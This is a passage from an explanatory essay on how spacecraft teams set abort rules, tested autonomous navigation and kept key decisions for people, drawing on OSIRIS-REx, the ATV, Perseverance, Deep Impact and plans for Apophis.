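All of this assumes that the software can calculate *p* accurately, but it relies on an error model that may be wrong. In the OSIRIS-REx example, the model's uncertainty was half its true size, so the software calculated a 0.5% chance of unsafe contact when the real chance was about 10%.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that something is badly wrong with the model, such as a shifted map, and that contact would then be unsafe half the time. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of every descent, even one for which the software calculates zero risk. Lowering the abort threshold from 0.5% to 0.1% wouldn't reduce this added risk, because the software's calculation doesn't include it. Aborting and trying again with the same map wouldn't reduce it either.

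One response is to add a margin, for example by setting the stated uncertainty above its best estimate. This protects against errors of the size someone anticipated, but a one-meter margin won't help if the map is off by ten meters. Margins also cause unnecessary aborts or rule out good sites when the model was already too cautious. Getzandanner and colleagues report that navigation at Bennu performed far better than the team had expected before arrival.

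An independent check can catch errors that a margin can't, because it doesn't use the same model. Suppose two independent monitors each miss 10% of dangerous approaches and raise a false alarm on 2% of safe ones. There are two ways to combine them:

| Rule | Dangerous approaches missed | Safe approaches aborted |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 2% |
| Abort if either monitor objects | 1% | about 4% |
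| Abort only if both object | 19% | 0.04% |

Letting either monitor trigger an abort suits a vehicle docking with a station, because it can try again. Requiring both monitors to agree may suit a spacecraft on its last attempt. But if the monitors share a sensor or a map, they will tend to fail together, and using two will help less than the table suggests.

Hayabusa's obstacle sensor was an independent check of this kind because it didn't rely on the spacecraft's estimate of its own position. But it raised so many alarms that the team stopped using it, which left nothing on board to detect rocks under the solar panels during the final descent.

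## Tests, rehearsals and approvals before authority was handed over

The Hayabusa team learned in rehearsals that their obstacle sensor raised too many alarms, so before the final descent they took away its authority to abort. Other teams also used tests and rehearsals to find out how far they could trust their software while a mistake would still do little harm. They could not rehearse everything, because some of the largest uncertainties were about the comet, asteroid or planet itself.

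### From a requirement to a limit on board

An abort threshold took effect only after someone loaded it onto the spacecraft and someone else allowed the descent to begin. The table lists these steps for the OSIRIS-REx wave-off rule, based on the accounts of Burns and Lauretta and of Getzandanner, Berry and colleagues in *Small-Body Proximity Operations & TAG*.

| Step | What it involved | Who was responsible |
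|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A chance of unsafe contact of no more than 1% | Part of the mission's requirements |
| Error model and simulation | Estimates of navigation and burn errors, then Monte Carlo runs of the descent | Navigators from KinetX and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center |
| Review | A study of Natural Feature Tracking and a readiness review | Outside experts in optical navigation, and the project |
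| Upload | Building, testing and sending the commands | Lockheed Martin's spacecraft team in Colorado |
| Final decision | Permission to rehearse and then to sample | Principal investigator and project manager, with NASA headquarters' agreement |

Planning for each phase of the work at Bennu began 12 weeks ahead. Once the project had approved a plan, the teams spent eight weeks building, testing and reviewing the commands. The final numbers for a burn usually came from pictures that reached Earth the day before the burn. The navigators had about eight hours to calculate a new trajectory and adjust the burn. Lockheed Martin's team sent the new commands the next day, typically a few hours before the spacecraft used them.

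The planners needed a default action in case an update never arrived. The spacecraft could carry out a preliminary version of the burn, skip the burn, or enter safe mode and fire its engines to move toward the Sun and away from Bennu. They used simulations to choose one of these for each burn. They kept the sunward burn for cases where the other two options might lead to a collision, because it could delay the mission by up to eight weeks. The spacecraft never had to use it at Bennu.

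Goddard engineers also checked KinetX's navigation with separate tools. They were supposed to be a completely independent team, but the two groups soon found it more useful to compare models and investigate differences together. This probably caught more errors from day to day, but it also made it easier for both groups to adopt the same wrong assumption.

### Four decisions kept for people

Before launch, the leaders of OSIRIS-REx named four "operational key decision points":

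1. choosing the main and backup sampling sites;
2. giving permission to rehearse and then collect the sample;
3. stowing the sample in the return capsule;
4. releasing the capsule toward Earth.

Lauretta, the principal investigator, was responsible for the science, budget and schedule. He delegated daily decisions to Burns, the project manager, who was also responsible for the spacecraft's safety. A Mission Planning Board of senior team members, partners and other stakeholders gave advice. The head of NASA's science directorate had to agree to all four decisions.

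Burns and Lauretta argue that preparing the case for headquarters was probably as valuable as getting its agreement, because the team had to defend its data and reasoning in several rounds of review. They were judging a process they had run themselves, but the claim is plausible, since a team that has to explain a criterion months in advance has time to find out if it doesn't work.

### Nightingale or Osprey

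By May 2019, the team had found fifty regions of Bennu worth considering. In July it cut the list to four: Nightingale, Osprey, Kingfisher and Sandpiper. None matched what the team had expected before launch, so it added a round of close flybys to study them.

The team compared how accurately the spacecraft could reach each site, how safe contact would be, how likely the spacecraft was to collect the required 60 g, and how interesting the material would be to scientists. Two sites ranked highest, for different reasons.

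| | Nightingale | Osprey |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wave-off | just under 8% | about a tenth of that |
| Fine-grained material | more, especially near the center | less |
| Scientific interest | higher, since its soil had probably received less radiation | lower |
| Main concern | the spacecraft might not reach the surface on the first attempt | the spacecraft might touch the surface and collect too little |

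Most of the board supported Nightingale, where a completed contact was more likely to collect enough material. They particularly wanted to avoid judging whether a doubtful sample was large enough, since nobody had tried the planned weighing method on a real sample.

The minority expected almost any contact to collect enough material, whatever the sampling model predicted, so they preferred the site where a wave-off was less likely.

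The disagreement was mostly about how much to trust the sampling model. The wave-off estimates came from navigation errors that the team could measure at Bennu, but the sampling estimates came from ground tests with artificial soil and from assumptions about Bennu's surface that nobody could confirm before the spacecraft touched it. Anyone who gave the sampling estimates little weight had no good reason to accept a tenfold increase in the chance of a wave-off.

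Lauretta and Burns both chose Nightingale, and headquarters agreed after a briefing on the case for each site. The spacecraft returned 121.6 g of sample, twice the requirement. Nightingale was therefore a good site, but this result doesn't show that Osprey would have been worse. If the ground at Osprey was as soft as at Nightingale, the minority may have been right that almost any contact would have worked.

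### Two rehearsals and a dispute about the second

The leaders had originally planned to make the second key decision before the first rehearsal. If the spacecraft then met preset criteria in each rehearsal, that approval would have carried through to the sampling attempt. After the switch from lidar to Natural Feature Tracking, the team couldn't set reliable criteria until it had seen the new system work at Bennu, so the leaders moved the decision to after the first rehearsal. Before that rehearsal, the operations team ran a full practice exercise, and the project held its own readiness review.

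On 14 April 2020, the spacecraft left orbit and carried out the Checkpoint burn, including the software's own correction. It descended to about 60 m above Nightingale, then backed away at 40 cm per second. Natural Feature Tracking recognized the features in its catalog, and its correction moved the spacecraft slightly closer to the intended path.

In the rehearsal, the software predicted a contact point 2.6 m from the target. The team had expected 98.3% of descents to end within an ellipse extending up to 6.3 m from its center. If that ellipse were a circle and the errors followed a bell curve, half of all descents would end within 2.6 m of the target. The rehearsal result was close to average, which is evidence that the error model was about right. By the same model, the actual touchdown, within 1 m of the target, was closer than about nine in ten descents would be.

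The team had planned to restart the computer while the spacecraft drifted away from Bennu, to clear its memory and return it to a state that engineers could copy on their simulator. The restart needed more people in the control center than pandemic rules then allowed, so the spacecraft went back into orbit without it and had to leave again in June. The detour took four weeks and used up the time set aside for the second rehearsal.

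The team could now either skip that rehearsal and try to collect a sample in August, as originally scheduled, or rehearse in August and delay the attempt until October. Getzandanner and colleagues report strong arguments for both options.

Supporters of going straight to sampling pointed to the success of the first rehearsal. The second would take the spacecraft down to about 40 m anyway, so they thought it might as well continue to the surface and rely on the automatic abort if something went wrong. Another rehearsal would also carry its own risks.

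Relying on the abort would protect the spacecraft, but the team could still lose its preferred site after a wave-off. A rehearsal that ended at 40 m would give the team flight data on the Matchpoint burn without that risk.

Project leaders chose to hold another rehearsal, which caused a delay of about two months. They had good reason to do so even though the first rehearsal had succeeded, because the spacecraft had not yet tried the Matchpoint burn, the last one before contact, on an approach to the site.

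On 11 August, the spacecraft carried out both burns and stayed within the expected limits. A sampling attempt that day would probably have worked, but a rehearsal can be worth holding even if it reveals no problems. Getzandanner and colleagues don't criticize the decision to rehearse, though they advise future missions to consider how much each extra rehearsal would add.

Both rehearsals ended far above 5 m, the height at which the software would check the hazard map. The team had practiced backing away from Bennu but had not tested the check that would decide whether to do so. Testing it realistically would have required sending the spacecraft toward a boulder.

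### When a preset rule no longer fitted

The third key decision came after the sampling, when the team had to choose between stowing the sample and keeping the option of another attempt. The team expected to have about 13 days to decide, and agreed in advance to lean toward stowing if the spacecraft measured at least 80 g of sample.

The team wanted at least a 90% chance that the true mass met the required 60 g. The weighing method had a standard deviation of 15 g, so a reading of 80 g, which is 1.33 standard deviations above 60 g, would give about a 91% chance.

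The mission never used the rule. Pictures showed that a rock had wedged open the flap on the sampling head, and material escaped each time the arm moved. This had never happened in the extensive ground tests. Measuring the sample's mass would have required extending the arm and spinning the spacecraft, which would certainly have lost more material. With headquarters' agreement, the leaders canceled the measurement and moved straight to stowing the sample.

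Here the signal delay allowed people to set aside the 80 g rule. The threshold was still mathematically sound, but the measurement it required had become harmful. If the team had programmed the weighing and the threshold into a fixed onboard sequence, the spacecraft could have followed its instructions correctly and still lost more material.

The last decision was much simpler. On 24 September 2023, the team would release the capsule if the spacecraft could do so and the predicted landing point lay within an agreed part of a military range in Utah. The release had to happen at one exact time, four hours before the capsule reached the atmosphere. People made the final choice at about 2 a.m., but they had done nearly all the work beforehand by showing which release conditions would lead to a safe landing.

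### Proving the escape before the approach

The space station partners required ESA to demonstrate each function of the first Automated Transfer Vehicle before relying on it for safety. ESA therefore had to show that the vehicle could get away from the station before bringing it close. The sequence De Pasquale describes took three weeks in March and April 2008.

| Date | Closest distance to the station | What the team tested |
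|---|---|---|
| 13 March | far away | A very small burn commanded by the independent abort computer |
| 14 March | far away | The full collision avoidance maneuver |
| 29 March | 3,500 m | Navigation by relative GPS, and an Escape |
| 31 March | 11 m | Laser navigation, the final approach, and the commands to hold, retreat and resume |
| 3 April | contact | Docking |

The small burn on 13 March tested whether the abort computer could operate its own thrusters. In ESA's *Jules Verne ready to demonstrate critical manoeuvre*, head of operations Alberto Novelli says the demonstrations had to satisfy the station partners as well as ESA. Russian and American representatives watched from the control center in Toulouse.

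The full maneuver the next day was risky because it put the vehicle into survival mode. ESA reports that about 60 controllers took part. The vehicle turned and steadied itself in less than 75 seconds, about as long as simulations had predicted. As expected, it stopped sending guidance data during the maneuver, so controllers had to estimate the burn from the ground.

At 3,500 m, the team compared the vehicle's own estimates of its position and velocity with those calculated on the ground. The estimates used by Flight Control Monitoring, the function that checked the vehicle's path, agreed with the ground's to within 12 m and 7 cm per second. The vehicle then carried out the Escape maneuver with an error of a few centimeters per second. Based on these results, it was allowed to come much closer two days later.

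To judge the approach on 31 March, the team compared the main navigation with a second source, checked that the vehicle stayed within its expected 3-sigma errors, and compared its path with independent measurements. One laser sensor differed from the other three by 0.2 degrees, but this was no reason to stop because it amounts to only about 4 cm at 11 m.

This test thoroughly checked the vehicle's navigation but only part of its monitoring. The team checked the positions and speeds that Flight Control Monitoring calculated. They didn't fly outside the corridor to see if it would order an abort, which would have been unreasonable near an occupied station. For that part, they relied on earlier analysis and ground tests.

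No demonstration could cover the last 11 m without docking. The engineers argued that if the vehicle flew correctly to 11 m, it should continue to do so, because it used the same navigation and control modes from about 20 m to contact and its sensors became more accurate as it approached. The results supported this argument, since the vehicle already met the mechanical conditions for docking when it was 12 m away.

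Teams in Toulouse, Houston and Moscow reviewed the reports, and the station's Mission Management Team gave the final permission to dock. The teams had only three days between the close approach and the docking, which was enough largely because they had agreed on the success criteria beforehand and only had to compare the flight data with them.

### Perseverance's vision system over the desert

Perseverance's team couldn't rehearse the landing at Mars, so they tested its landing software on Earth. In NASA's *The Perseverance of Testing*, Swati Mohan, who led guidance operations for the mission, describes a "trifecta of testing" made up of hardware tests, simulations and flights.

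The hardware tests covered vacuum, vibration, temperature and electrical compatibility. The engineers varied conditions such as light and wind in simulation to see how the software would respond. A simulation could include the whole descent to Jezero, but its pictures and sensor errors were only as realistic as the engineers made them.

For the first flight tests, the team mounted the vision system on a helicopter. This gave it real pictures of many kinds of terrain, but a helicopter doesn't descend like a Mars lander. In December 2014, the team moved testing to the Mojave Desert, where it used Xombie, a small rocket that Masten Space Systems built to take off and land vertically. On two flights, the system worked out the rocket's position during descent and directed it to a safer landing point.

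The rocket flights tested the connection between the position estimate and the divert, which the helicopter flights had not. JPL's Andrew Johnson told NASA that these tests secured the system's final acceptance for the mission. Nikolas Trawny, another JPL engineer, said that they "laid pretty much all remaining doubts to rest". But two successes can't establish a low failure rate, because a system that failed three times in ten would still pass two tests in a row about half the time. The case for the system had to combine evidence from the flights, simulations and hardware tests.

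In 2019, a copy of the final system flew on a helicopter over Death Valley. This last check was useful because earlier flights had used development versions, and engineers can introduce faults when they turn a prototype into flight hardware.

No test on Earth could show that the stored map matched the ground at Jezero as the lander's camera would see it. The team could check the method over deserts, using maps of those deserts, but the Martian map's first real test was the landing, when lessons from a failure could have helped only the designers of a later mission.

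### Practicing for an unknown comet

Deep Impact's team could test the software in space, but they didn't know what the target looked like. Mastrodemos and colleagues describe three levels of simulation. Most runs used a simplified copy of the navigation calculations with random errors. Others ran the actual flight code, and a third group ran that code with the attitude control system on a test bench to check the commands and their connection.

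For each model comet, the team tried 124 directions for the rotation axis and 72 starting orientations. That makes 8,928 combinations, which is probably why several of the published results come from about 9,000 runs. For the most awkward version of the two-lobed comet, at most 0.05% of about 100,000 simulations missed.

The engineers also increased the errors to find out when performance would begin to suffer. The software could cope with about six times the expected noise in the spacecraft's attitude measurements and three times the expected drift. Such a test is often more informative than another thousand runs with the expected errors, because it shows how wrong the error model can be before performance suffers.

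During the six-month cruise to the comet, the team tried AutoNav on the Moon and Jupiter, ran a self-test and held an in-flight demonstration of the encounter, according to Wissler and colleagues. These tests used the real cameras and computers. But the Moon and Jupiter lacked the comet's bright dust cloud and weren't approaching at 10 km per second. The impactor also stayed attached to the flyby spacecraft until a day before the collision, so the team couldn't test its steering in free flight before then.

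Budget cuts had made the tests harder and reduced what the spacecraft could do alone. The project had removed a communication link between the flyby spacecraft's two main computers, so if one had failed during the encounter and the other had taken over, people on Earth would have had to reconfigure the spacecraft and restart its commands. A signal took about 15 minutes to make the round trip, which was too long for them to recover from a failure in the last few minutes.

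The simulations had covered a problem that the planned burn sizes did not account for. Mastrodemos and colleagues had found that moving shadows on a rotating comet could create a false sideways speed of up to a few meters per second. In flight, AutoNav apparently miscalculated the impactor's sideways speed before the first burn, which made the second far larger than planned. An error of less than 1 m/s would explain the flown burns, so shadows may have caused it, as well as or instead of drift in the camera's pointing.

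### Limits that people settled late

Teams that decided late could use what they had learned on the way, but had less time for testing. The missions handled this differently.

| Limit or setting | When people settled it | Why they waited | Chance to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perseverance's Safe Targets Map | Planned for before launch | They already had pictures from orbit | Simulation, with the landing as the first real use |
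| Deep Impact's brightness cutoff | Planned for 60 to 10 days before impact | They didn't know how dusty the comet was | Simulation with several values |
| Deep Impact's camera exposures | 30 hours before impact | They were unsure how bright the nucleus was | The team had tested the commands for switching to the alternatives |
| OSIRIS-REx's hazard map | Before the sampling attempt | They needed close pictures of Bennu | No rehearsal went low enough to use it |

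The choice of exposure settings for Deep Impact was the safest kind to make late. Kubitschek describes how the team had already built each version of the imaging sequences, so people only had to pick one.

The brightness cutoff was harder to prepare for. The team planned to choose it during the approach, using the high-resolution camera's pictures of the comet's dust, but soon after launch they discovered that this camera was out of focus. Scientists could sharpen its pictures by computer, but leaving a setting until late still carries the risk that the instrument needed to choose it won't work as planned.

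OSIRIS-REx had the largest late change, because the team had to replace the abort rule itself, not just a number in it. They could test the new software and map on the ground, but they didn't use the map in flight until the first descent that needed it. The alternative was to keep the old distance check, which the team had tested well but designed for a much smoother asteroid. The new rule was clearly better, despite being lightly tested, because it was based on Bennu's real boulders.

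In the rehearsals and demonstrations, the vehicles mostly behaved as the teams expected, and most of the surprises during the actual events came from the targets. Bennu's surface gave way more easily than expected, and a rock jammed the sampling head in a way nobody had seen in tests. More rehearsals at 40 m would not have revealed either problem.

### Plans for Apophis

The OSIRIS-REx spacecraft, renamed OSIRIS-APEX, is on its way to the asteroid Apophis and is due to arrive in 2029, shortly after Apophis passes close to Earth. *Opportunities for Greater Autonomy for OSIRIS-APEX Spacecraft Operations at Apophis* (Moreau, Adam and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to give the spacecraft's software more authority, partly because the team will have only about two thirds of the budget it had for similar work at Bennu.

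At Bennu, people regularly worked two shifts a day, six days a week, to send the spacecraft new predictions of its position. Apophis will be harder to map because it rotates once in about 30 hours, compared with 4.3 hours for Bennu. The spacecraft will have to take pictures every few hours for long periods and point accurately nearly all the time.

The team therefore wants to use Natural Feature Tracking throughout the visit, not just for a descent. The software would update its estimate of the spacecraft's position every two or three hours and use it to point the instruments. The goal is to get good pictures of at least 70% of the surface. In a simulation of one mapping phase, this method achieved 82%, compared with 42% when people sent updates twice a week.

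The change would also affect how people approve the spacecraft's actions. At Bennu, they could check each new trajectory file before sending it. At Apophis, the software would pass its own estimates straight to the attitude control system, which Moreau and colleagues acknowledge makes it difficult to analyze the spacecraft's safety in advance. They plan to send a trajectory from the ground about once a week, as a backup and to help the onboard software detect faults. This trajectory would provide a partly independent check, but it could be several days old.

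The team is considering a way to keep more of the advance checking for burns. The spacecraft would hold one of a few approved attitudes and fire its thrusters in three fixed directions, one after another. Only the lengths of the firings would change between burns. This would be slightly less accurate than turning the spacecraft to the ideal direction, but people could check the attitudes once instead of before every burn.

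The plans also remove the automatic sunward burn. Safe mode could include this burn at Bennu because the small thruster firings that steady the spacecraft might change its speed by 1 to 2 cm per second. Its orbital speed was only about 4.5 to 8 cm per second, so in the worst case it could have hit Bennu within 12 hours. People might have needed 24 hours or more to discover the dangerous path.

The burn protected against this, but it could send the spacecraft away from Bennu at any point in the mission, so planners had to prepare a way back for every phase. Moreau and colleagues put the chance of a dangerous safe-mode event at less than 1% over the whole Bennu campaign, and the spacecraft had entered safe mode only once since its launch in 2016. For Apophis, they decided to leave out the burn and accept the risk, which they call negligible.

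"Negligible" may be too strong for a risk bounded only at 1%, since that was also the limit for unsafe contact at Bennu. But the spacecraft has already delivered its sample, so losing the spacecraft would matter less now than in 2020. The smaller team also has less time to prepare return routes that it will almost certainly never need.
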